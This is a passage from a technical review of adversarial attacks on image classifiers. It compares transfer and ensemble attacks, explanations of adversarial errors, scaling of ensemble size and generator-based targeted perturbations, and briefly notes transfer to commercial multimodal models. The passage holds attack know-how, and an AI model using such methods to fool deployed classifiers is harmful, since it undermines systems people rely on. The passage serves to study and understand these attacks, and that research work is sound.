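Plain BIM is a weak baseline for transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings, computing most of them on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. BIM, which they call I-FGSM, transferred worst of all the gradient-based attacks they tested. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often, on 54.6% of images, although it fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute BIM's poor transfer to overfitting on the source network.

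Momentum is a simple remedy. At each step, the attack adds the newest gradient to a running total and follows the sign of the total $g$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1}$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, stops one steep gradient from dominating. Momentum is also a kind of averaging, because directions that recur from step to step build up while those that keep reversing cancel out.

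Newer methods include Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) and Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS). MEF searches for perturbations in flat regions, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. Such perturbations are less likely to depend on quirks of the source network. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. The table shows how often each attack, computed on ResNet-50 alone, fooled four other networks, the last two of which are transformers.

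| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| BIM with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

All of these except FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 99% of the time, so white-box strength is almost useless for predicting how well they transfer. Attacks made with a single source network can evidently transfer very well. The gap between averaged perturbations and OPS would be much smaller than the gap with BIM, and OPS might be stronger.

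The published figures aren't enough to tell which is stronger, because the two studies used different photographs and different budgets. The budget of 16/255 is about 0.063, compared with the 0.02 that Menn and colleagues used. No other group appears to have repeated the averaging experiment, or run these newer attacks, at the smaller budget. Wang and colleagues also measured only success rates, not whether OPS perturbations look like noise or like the object in the photograph. Noise would show that a perturbation can transfer well without recognizable content, while a resemblance to the object would support the idea that visible content and transfer go together.

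Averaging can also help without extra networks. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages several adversarial versions of an image, including ones an attacker would normally discard while tuning. This consistently improved transfer from Inception-v3 to other networks. Some of the gain that Menn and colleagues found could therefore come from averaging itself.

The choice of source network matters too. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that plain PGD on a specially regularized network transferred better than momentum attacks on an ordinarily trained one. Attacks on that single network could also transfer better than attacks on an ensemble of poor source networks. Menn and colleagues tried only ResNet-50 as a single source, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

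The weak baseline matters a great deal for a claim that recognizable perturbations are generally stronger than noisy ones. It matters less for the experiment's original purpose, which was to test whether the averaged perturbations could still fool networks. An accuracy of 13.2% shows that they can, and random noise is a sufficient baseline for that conclusion.

### One perturbation for many networks

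Menn and colleagues attacked each network separately and averaged the finished perturbations. The standard way to use several networks is to compute one perturbation against all of them together. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, do this by minimizing a weighted sum of attack losses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_i(x+\delta)$$

Here $L_i$ falls as the attack on network $i$ succeeds, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. After each step, the attack recomputes every network's gradient on the shared perturbation. In Cai and colleagues' version, a network stops affecting the gradient once it is wrong by a set margin, so the remaining steps concentrate on networks that still give the right label.

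A joint attack and an average of BIM perturbations can change the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose brightening the pixel slightly would increase one network's error by 0.9 units and reduce the errors of two others by 0.1 each. A joint attack with equal weights brightens the pixel because the total error rises by 0.7. BIM changes the pixel by the same amount for each network, however steep the gradient. Two of the three perturbations darken the pixel, so their average does too. The joint attack is optimized for total error on its source networks, so it should usually do better on them. It isn't clear which approach would transfer better to other networks, since averaging might keep one unusual network from dominating.

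Cai and colleagues attacked 20 networks jointly with a budget of 16/255 and fooled VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 on at least 99.8% of images. The researchers could adjust the weights given to the 20 networks after seeing the test network's scores, so these were not pure transfer attacks. But they needed an average of only 1.2 tries per image, and the first try used equal weights and no feedback, so the first perturbation must have worked on at least about four in five images. Averaged BIM used a third of Cai and colleagues' budget but more than 13 times as many source networks, and it fooled DenseNet-121 on at least 87% of the photographs that network had originally classified correctly.

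A good single-model attack can beat a small joint ensemble. When Wang and colleagues used momentum to attack ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, the perturbations fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%. OPS fooled both far more often using ResNet-50 alone.

Giving every network equal weight, as Menn and colleagues did, may also make the attack somewhat weaker. Wang and colleagues call equal weighting suboptimal, but in their tests only one of the four adaptive methods they recommend beat it, by 0.3 points on average. Yang and colleagues found larger gains. With momentum and four source networks, adaptive methods raised average success from 72.6% to as much as 80.4%.

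### Equal computing budgets

The averaged perturbations required far more computation than the single-model baseline. Single-model BIM computes 50 gradients per photograph, one for each step, while the averaged version computes 135,000 over its 2,700 runs. A joint attack on all 270 networks with the same number of steps would need 13,500, a tenth as many. Menn and colleagues did not give the single-model attack comparable computation, for example by using noisy copies, random restarts or transformed images.

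Yang and colleagues offer the best evidence on whether additional networks help when the amount of computation stays the same. Their method uses four networks, drawn at random from 20, at each of ten steps. The ordinary joint attack uses the same four networks throughout, so both methods compute 40 gradients per image. With momentum, the ordinary attack succeeded 72.6% of the time and theirs 88.4%, averaged over eight test networks that included several with defenses. Using all 20 networks at every step raised success only to 93.2% and took five times the computation.

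Yang and colleagues also tried one network per step, which compares a single-model attack with a many-model attack that uses the same amount of computation. The rotating attack did better there too, and its advantage grew as the number of networks per step fell. Averaging over many networks would therefore probably keep some of its advantage over BIM if both used the same amount of computation. It is harder to predict whether it would keep any advantage over OPS, because they did not combine rotation with OPS.

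## Whether the recognizable part causes the errors

Averaged perturbations are recognizable and also strong against unseen networks, but their recognizability may not explain their strength. To look for a link, Menn and colleagues cut each averaged perturbation along the outline of the object in the photograph and tested the two pieces separately. The piece on the object caused far more errors than the piece on the background, but this doesn't show whether the errors depend on anything a person could recognize.

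### Cutting perturbations along the object's outline

Menn and colleagues found recognizable features hard to define precisely, so they counted everything inside the object's outline as recognizable, reasoning that people identify an object mainly from that area rather than the background. The outlines came from ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to the labeled object. The researchers kept one piece of each perturbation, set each value in that piece to either 0.02 or −0.02, and tested the altered photographs on the same four networks as before.

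| Perturbation (budget 0.02) | Accuracy, with noisy copies (MM+G) | Accuracy, without them (MM) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Object only | 32.2% to 37.0% | 32.9% to 39.2% |
| Background only | 60.6% to 69.0% | 65.0% to 69.8% |

The ranges cover BIM, CW and DeepFool. The object pieces were stronger despite being smaller. Objects filled about 45% of the image (an object-to-background area ratio of 0.83), and the L2 norm of the object piece was about 9% lower.

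The background piece also contributes to the errors. Adding it to the object piece, which gives the whole perturbation, lowered average accuracy by a further 12 to 24 points, to between 13% and 20%.

The researchers also varied the budget from 0.01 to 0.1. In the version without noisy copies, object perturbations lowered accuracy to 11.3% at a budget of 0.1, while accuracy under background perturbations leveled off at 61.4% to 66.9%. Raising the budget for background perturbations from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by only three or four more points.

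The results at high budgets are harder to interpret because random noise of the same size on the object might cause errors too. A change of 0.1, for example, is about 25 brightness steps. Menn and colleagues report results for random noise only at 0.02, where it had no effect even though it covered the whole image. The comparison at 0.02 is therefore the most informative.

### Position and appearance

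In 2022, Menn and colleagues called recognizable information the "key conspirator" behind a network's errors. In the later version, they give recognizable features an important role but do not rule out other causes. The split supports this more cautious claim, because a change can fall on an object without looking like it.

Menn and colleagues judged by eye that the object pieces matched the recognizable features well. But cutting along the outline would make almost any pattern look like the object. Static cut to the shape of a shark has a shark's silhouette, and the background piece has a shark-shaped hole, so a person might be able to name the animal from either piece. The background piece was still weak, so a recognizable silhouette is evidently not enough to make a perturbation strong.

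Placing the changes on the object isn't enough to cause errors either, since random noise there had no effect at a budget of 0.02. The arrangement of the changes within the object must matter. But an arrangement can match a network's weights without depicting anything, as in the linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s.

One-pixel attacks help show how much a perturbation's position matters, because a single pixel is too small to look like anything. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separated each object from its background and limited the attack's search to one region at a time. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing one pixel in either region could change a network's label, but the object was far more vulnerable than the background.

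A single pixel can't show a recognizable object, so recognizable content can't explain this difference. In the test by Menn and colleagues, the object pieces lowered accuracy by roughly two to four times as many percentage points as the background pieces. The position of the pieces could plausibly explain part of that gap.

Background changes alone can also fool a network when an attacker tailors them to it. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a white-box PGD attack on Inception v3 that changed only pixels outside a box around the object. On nine photographs, the network's average confidence in the correct label fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct label never appeared among its top ten guesses. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that classifiers resisted FGSM better after researchers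 removed the background and the part of the perturbation that fell on it.

The background pieces in the averaged perturbations may be weak because each network responds to different background changes, and averaging cancels these out. Networks probably respond more similarly to changes in the object, since the label refers to it. This would explain why the object piece transfers better, whether or not people can recognize the features the networks share.

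To separate the effect of appearance from that of position, researchers would need two perturbations that cover the same object, have the same size and come from the same source networks. People should be able to recognize the object in only one of them. Researchers might produce the unrecognizable one by optimizing against all 270 networks while penalizing resemblance to a negative of the photograph. Both perturbations would need the same outline, so that the silhouette didn't reveal the object. If the unrecognizable perturbation were much weaker on unseen networks, recognizable content would probably be causing many of the errors. If it were equally strong, that content would be unnecessary.

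A second control would test whether recognizable content is enough to cause errors. Researchers could make a negative of the object without using any network, by darkening its bright parts and brightening its dark parts by 0.02. This perturbation might well be weak, because ordinary changes in lighting alter contrast by much more. Menn and colleagues report neither control.

### Similarity between attacks

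Menn and colleagues' second argument is based on the similarity between perturbations from different attacks. If untargeted attacks work by masking an object's important features, different algorithms should produce similar perturbations, because those features don't depend on the algorithm. Averaging did raise the cosine similarity, from at most 0.31 with one source network to as much as 0.64 with many networks and noisy copies.

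The increase in similarity fits their account, but the attacks still did not produce identical perturbations. Using ten noisy copies per network should have canceled more noise, yet it raised the similarity only slightly. BIM, CW and DeepFool therefore probably differ in systematic ways that averaging doesn't remove.

The researchers also calculated these similarities only inside the object's outline, so we can't tell from the figures whether perturbations agree more on the object than on the background. Agreement between attacks doesn't require recognizable features either. If the source networks had all learned the same invisible pattern, different attacks would converge on that too.

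### Non-robust features and the relabeling experiment

In the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, networks share such patterns because the patterns help them predict labels. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they use two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

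A feature is useful if it meets the first condition for some $\rho$ above zero, which means it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it also meets the second for some $\gamma$ above zero, which means it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma$ of zero or more. Neither condition refers to human perception.

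Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabeling experiment to test whether perturbations contain such features. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and changed the image's label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat", although a person would still see only a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

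| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the experiment more demanding. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animal will label ordinary dogs as cats and do badly on the test. An accuracy of 43.7% across ten classes therefore means the network learned something useful from the perturbations. The random version is less conclusive because a perturbation can slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, which Ilyas and colleagues call robust feature leakage.

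They also used the experiment to explain transfer, where perturbations made for one network fool another. They trained five network designs on images perturbed with a ResNet-50 and relabeled by a fixed rule. ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. We would expect this if perturbations transfer because networks rely on similar features.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a successful replication on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for a fixed rule. The researchers then made perturbations that fooled one network while other networks of the same design still gave the original label. Training on images with these perturbations gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The paper calls these perturbations adversarial bugs because they exploit blind spots in one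 set of trained weights rather than patterns in the data.

These bugs were also fragile. Small random crops, rotations, flips and color changes restored the original label for 85.7% of the images, compared with only 4.5% when the perturbation came from ordinary PGD.

To estimate how common bugs are, the researchers measured how much each successful perturbation changed the outputs of four other networks. They scaled the measure so that 1 was the typical difference between two clean images from the original and target classes. By this measure, small perturbations relied on bugs much more often than large ones. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

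Averaging perturbations over many networks should remove most bugs, which would help the averaged perturbations transfer whether or not people could recognize them. If non-robust features are incomprehensible to people, as a strict reading of the theory holds, an unrecognizable perturbation on the object could be just as strong as a recognizable one.

Menn and colleagues interpret the relabeling experiment differently. They suggest that a perturbation toward "cat" contains faint cat features that people could recognize in principle. The new label would then be correct for the perturbation, though not for the photograph, and a network could learn what cats look like from those features. They present this as only a partial explanation.

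This idea could still be right even though individual perturbations are noisy, because training on tens of thousands of images lets a network find a pattern too faint to see in any one of them, much as averaging 2,700 perturbations can reveal a shark. But the published evidence for recognizable features in targeted perturbations comes mostly from pairs of similar classes, such as a hen and a cock. Menn and colleagues acknowledge that when the classes are very different, different networks add different features, which tend to cancel out in the average. Most random targets in the relabeling experiment would have been very different from the original class.

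The two theories are also partly compatible. If a change of 0.02 per pixel can reverse a feature's usual relationship with the label, the feature is non-robust by definition, even if people can recognize it at higher contrast. The masking effect could therefore work through non-robust features. Menn and colleagues dispute the further assumption that people can't understand these features. The relabeling experiment can't settle this, because it measures what a network learns from perturbations, not what people can see in them.

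### Entangled features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest how non-robust features could be related to recognizable ones. A robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a non-robust feature to the texture of its nose. The texture alone means little to a person and is easy to change, but it belongs to the same dog. Springer and colleagues call such non-robust features entangled and distinguish them from features that respond to unrelated artifacts in the dataset.

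To test for entanglement, Springer and colleagues first used the relabeling method to train a network that should rely only on non-robust features. They then made test images in which only robust features were useful. They made each one by altering a randomly chosen image until a robust network represented it in nearly the same way as a second image, and they gave it the second image's label.

If robust and non-robust features came from unrelated patterns, the network should have done no better than chance on these images. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, its accuracy ranged from 21.4% to 23.4% across the four main tests. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, it ranged from 24.3% to 31.4%.

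Robust feature leakage might have inflated these scores, so the researchers repeated the test with a network trained on labels set by a fixed rule. Any robust features this network had learned would point to the wrong class and lower its score. Accuracy was 21.8% to 24.4% on the ImageNet images, where the overlap is clear, but 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, which is close to chance. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds on what entangled features can achieve.

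Each perturbation might alter fragments that mean nothing to a person, and averaging could combine them into a recognizable animal. This theory fits the averaging results better than its rivals do.

It would also mean that a perturbation's strength doesn't come from being recognizable. Changing the texture of the nose could fool a network even if nobody could tell that the perturbation depicted a nose. An unrecognizable perturbation on the object might then remain fairly strong if it altered enough of these fragments.

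The experiment is limited because Springer and colleagues tested for overlap with features that robust networks use, not features that people had identified. Robust features are often easier to interpret, but the two groups aren't the same.

### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) traces the errors to the way networks store features. A layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more features through superposition, in which their directions overlap slightly. This works well when few features occur in the same image.

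The drawback is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose an attacker activates feature $i$ by a small amount $a_i$, and its direction overlaps with that of a target feature by $o_i$. The total effect on the target is

$$\sum_i a_i\, o_i$$

Each feature's contribution can be negligible while the sum is large, just as thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in a linear classifier. The attacker can repeat this at every layer. The features used in the attack can be unrelated apart from their overlap with the target, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

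Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to an attack that changed each input by 10% of the average input norm. With another attack designed for these small networks, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

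Causation also seemed to run in the other direction, from robustness to superposition. Training the small networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because researchers can't yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for robust ResNet-18 networks than for ordinary ones, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition.

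Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in the network's last stage. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 for images attacked with FGSM, and 351 for images attacked with PGD. FGSM also fools networks, so a large increase in active features at that stage can't be necessary for an error. They accept that other causes may contribute and that they can't measure how much superposition matters in real networks.

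Superposition could explain why an attack on ResNet-50 works better on that network than an averaged perturbation does, since the attacker can exploit the network's particular pattern of interference. How superposition would explain the object-shaped averages is less clear. If separately trained networks arrange their features differently, averaging should cancel much of the interference. If the networks share some interference, superposition could explain why the averages are strong, but their recognizable content would then be incidental.

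### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that networks are easy to fool because they assign far too many images to each class. They study each class's perceptual manifold, which is the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats but also a vast number of images that look like static to people. If the set extends through nearly all of image space, any photograph of a dog will be close to some image in it.

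To sample the set, the researchers started from random static and changed the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then measured how widely the samples varied, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10.

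On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, it was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed a similar gap. Its ratio was just as high for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

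A simplified model shows why this could make networks vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ available dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ measures the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid doesn't cover adds one-sixth to the first term. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and the radii they chose, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extended in every dimension.

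The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower participation ratios. Even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Samples began to look like real objects only when the ratio was especially low. One network that withstood attacks on 71.07% of images produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, which withstood attacks on 43.21%, produced unrecognizable samples with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

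The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, not the dimension of the set in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if it is above 90% for one image, it stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. The set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, except at the limits of black and white. The samples start from static that is already spread almost evenly, so a network that becomes confident after a small change to the static will tend to get a high ratio. This makes the link between high ratios and short distances less surprising.

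Salvatore and colleagues doubt that non-robust features can fully explain adversarial errors, because robust networks shrink the whole set instead of just ignoring particular features. Their theory explains why an unrecognizable perturbation can fool an ordinary network, so it gives no reason to expect such a perturbation to be weaker in a white-box attack. For transfer attacks, the result would depend on how much the sets of different networks overlap, which they did not measure. The theory also doesn't explain why averaged perturbations resemble negatives of the object, or why the part of the perturbation on the object causes most of the errors.

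## Targeted attacks and larger ensembles

An untargeted attack can succeed just by weakening the evidence for the correct label, but a targeted attack must also supply evidence for a particular wrong label. If recognizable content helps fool classifiers, strong targeted perturbations should tend to contain features of the target class.

### The generation effect

Menn and colleagues averaged targeted perturbations with the same procedure they used for untargeted attacks and found features of the target class, which they call the generation effect. Their two examples are CW attacks. In a photograph of a Siamese cat with the target "tiger", the fur turned orange, the stripes became more pronounced and the eyes changed from blue to orange. A hen with the target "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, a green patch below its head and more colorful feathers.

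The researchers exaggerated these changes for display. They scaled each perturbation until its largest value was 0.5, half the range from black to white, and added it to the photograph. Including the photograph makes a target easier to recognize than in their untargeted experiments, where people saw only the perturbation. The photograph already shows a cat, so a few stripes and some orange fur are enough to suggest a tiger.

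Menn and colleagues did not test whether people or classifiers could identify the targets, and they do not report how often the averaged perturbations produced the target label on unseen networks. Their two examples show that target features can emerge from averaging, but not how often they do or how strong the resulting attacks are.

The researchers chose similar classes because averaging gave inconclusive results for very different ones. There are few ways to make a hen look like a cock, and most networks' perturbations enlarge the crest. But a car could become a snake in many ways. One network's perturbation might put a head on the hood while another's puts scales along the door, and averaging leaves only a faint trace of each. Masking avoids this problem because the object to be weakened is in the same place for every network.

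Untargeted attacks can also produce the generation effect. On MNIST, one averaged BIM perturbation for a handwritten 1 contained a blurred 4, similar to the clear 7 in the CW average. Adding just a stroke or two turns a 1 into either digit, so many of the networks' perturbations probably added the same strokes.

### Fitting one perturbation to all the networks

The features of distant classes cancel because the attack on each network runs separately. A joint attack, which fits one perturbation to all the source networks, may avoid this. Liu, Chen and colleagues use one in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024, revised December 2025). Their attack minimizes the loss for the target label, averaged equally across the networks.

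Suppose the first few steps leave a faint curve on the car's hood that slightly raises several networks' scores for "snake." The attack computes every network's next gradient on this same image, so the gradients can strengthen the existing curve instead of starting a different snake elsewhere. Separate attacks don't share an image, so they have no such way to converge on one version of the target.

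A joint attack doesn't necessarily produce a visible object. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. They made ten attacked versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, targeting the labels the networks considered least likely. They then looked for the images that most strongly activated individual neurons.

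One neuron in VGG-16 responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs. It also responded to attacked images of other objects, most of which the network now labeled as birds, but it did not respond to attacked photographs of birds. Dong and colleagues concluded that such neurons respond to patches associated with a label and don't truly detect the object.

This is evidence that an attack can activate "bird" features without showing people a bird. However, the researchers examined the same three networks they had attacked, so the perturbations could have exploited quirks of those networks. They also inspected the attacked photographs rather than the magnified perturbations, where a faint bird might have been easier to see.

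### How success grows with the number of networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested much larger ensembles. They collected 64 source networks, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. They attacked 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, with "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" and "bird" as the target classes. The seven test networks included Swin transformers and two families of convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt.

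The success rate fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Here $T$ is the number of source networks. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 networks to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The slope $\alpha$ measures how much a doubling helps. The researchers found that, for a given target class, $\alpha$ depended only on the test network's architecture. The constant $C$ also varied with the attack's settings.

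The trend the formula describes can't continue indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. For the five targets, the formula's mean squared error was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, with success measured from 0 to 1, so its predictions were typically off by about five or six percentage points. Results for small ensembles varied widely with the choice of networks.

More networks should help, according to a mathematical argument that treats the source networks as independent draws from some population. As the number of networks $T$ grows, the best perturbation for the sample approaches the best one for the whole population. The distance between the two attacked images shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the excess loss in proportion to $1/T$. But the logarithmic formula doesn't follow from this argument, and real networks are not independent draws. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge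 that theirs were all public models trained on ImageNet, and they use the theory only as motivation.

Larger ensembles also meant more updates to the perturbation. The main algorithm makes a small update for each source network in each of its 40 steps, so it makes 40 updates with one network and 2,560 with 64. Some of the gain could come from the additional updates, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more networks helped even when the amount of computation stayed the same.

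The logarithmic trend also appeared in untargeted attacks, but the researchers had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see it because untargeted success quickly approached 100% with larger budgets. Targeted attacks at 8/255 still had room to improve. In one comparison with "car" and "ship" as targets, the main algorithm succeeded on 58% to 79% of images, depending on the target and test network.

Ensembles of this size remain unusual. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) uses four source networks, two convolutional and two transformers. For one competing method, it expands the ensemble to 28 by including seven saved training stages of each network. Wang and colleagues recommend making varied versions of a few networks as a compromise, since training many separate ones takes a lot of computation. Versions of the same network probably share more quirks than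 separately designed networks do, so 28 of them may count as fewer than 28 separate networks in the formula.

Targeted perturbations also transfer to commercial multimodal models, which process both images and text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that removing source models from the ensemble makes the attack less successful.

### Gradient conflict

Adding networks helps less if the attack averages their gradients. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured the average gradient after ten steps of BIM with momentum, using between 1 and 30 networks. The average shrank toward zero as they added networks, an effect they call gradient conflict. They suggest that the gradients of ordinary networks have little recognizable content and point in nearly random directions, so the gradients cancel out.

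A small average gradient doesn't necessarily stop the attack. BIM with momentum updates the image using only the signs of the accumulated gradient, so every pixel can still move by a full step. The direction of the step is a more serious problem, because it may be a compromise that helps little on any one network. This fits the finding that the method's success still rose with the size of the ensemble but remained lower than that of the alternatives.

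Two of those alternatives are the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) and the common weakness attack (CWA). SVRE reduces the variation among the gradients that guide the attack. CWA looks for perturbations that lie close to a good solution for every network, in regions where the loss changes slowly. It makes these steps:

1. Start from the current image and make a small update using the first network's gradient.
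2. Compute the second network's gradient on the updated image, make another small update, and continue through the ensemble.
3. Treat the total change over the whole pass as the gradient for a larger step.

Each network's gradient therefore reflects the changes already made for the others. With both SVRE and CWA, the gradient did not fade as the ensemble grew. In their main experiments, Liu, Chen and colleagues combined CWA with a method that averages each network's gradients over copies of the image with altered frequencies.

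Gradient conflict is compatible with Menn and colleagues' finding that averaging gradients reveals recognizable objects, because gradients can be mostly random and still share a weak pattern. Suppose each gradient has a length of 1 and includes a shared component of 0.1. Averaging 30 gradients reduces the random part to about 0.18, so the average is about a fifth as long as each original gradient and is still mostly noise. Averaging 270 gradients reduces the random part to about 0.06, which is smaller than the shared component.

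The component that perturbations share across networks is probably weaker in targeted attacks when the target class is distant from the original, because the features to add vary more between networks than the features to remove. This would explain why plain averaging revealed sharks and frogs in untargeted perturbations but didn't reveal snakes in targeted perturbations of car images.

### Perturbations that resemble their targets

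Liu, Chen and colleagues also report that their perturbations looked more like the target as the ensemble grew. Most of the photographs must have shown something very different from the five targets, so joint optimization seems to work for distant classes where averaging separate perturbations did not. However, the evidence consists of pictures, and the researchers neither asked people to name the objects nor tested whether classifiers could recognize them.

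They infer that success rates are closely related to how interpretable the perturbations are. Both increased with ensemble size, but that doesn't mean one caused the other. Like averaging, a larger ensemble removes patterns that work on only a few networks, which could improve transfer and interpretability separately.

A better test would compare individual perturbations made with the same ensemble. If people identified the target more often in the perturbations that transferred best, ensemble size could not explain the link. That result still wouldn't prove causation, since some photographs may make both recognition and transfer easier.

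At large budgets, people can easily see the targets. With all 64 networks and a budget of 64/255, a quarter of the range from black to white, the attacked images showed cats' fur, vehicles' tires, ships' cargo, deer's antlers and birds' feathers. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe this as image generation, with the target's features drawn over the original textures. These features are strong evidence that the source networks' gradients contain information about what the objects look like. But we can learn little about adversarial errors from success at this budget, since people can see the target too.

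### Generators that draw the target

In 2021, two groups obtained much better targeted transfer from a single source network by training a generator, a second neural network that takes a photograph and produces a perturbation for it in one pass. The attacker trains the generator on many photographs, so it tends to learn patterns that suit the target class in general rather than patterns that work for only one photograph.

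In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue that ordinary targeted attacks transfer poorly because they exploit the boundaries between classes, which differ from network to network. They trained their generator to make the source network's outputs for perturbed images resemble its outputs for real photographs of the target class. They also trained it to do this for rotated, cropped and recolored copies. With a VGG-19 source network and a budget of 16/255, one version of the attack produced the target label on DenseNet-121 for 45.5% of images, compared with 0.3% for PGD.

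Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, built a generator that can aim for many classes. It receives the target label along with the photograph and limits its raw output $f$ with

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(f)$$

The output of $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than ε. To target all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers trained 20 generators with 50 target classes each. With Inception-v3 as the source network, the generators' attacks succeeded on an average of 29.1% of images across six unseen networks. No gradient-based attack in the comparison exceeded 4.7% on any of the six.

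The researchers then tested whether classifiers could recognize the target class from the perturbation alone. They took 1,000 perturbations from a generator trained on Inception-v3, stretched them to the full range of pixel values and gave them to other networks. Average confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. For perturbations from BIM with momentum, it was below 0.01.

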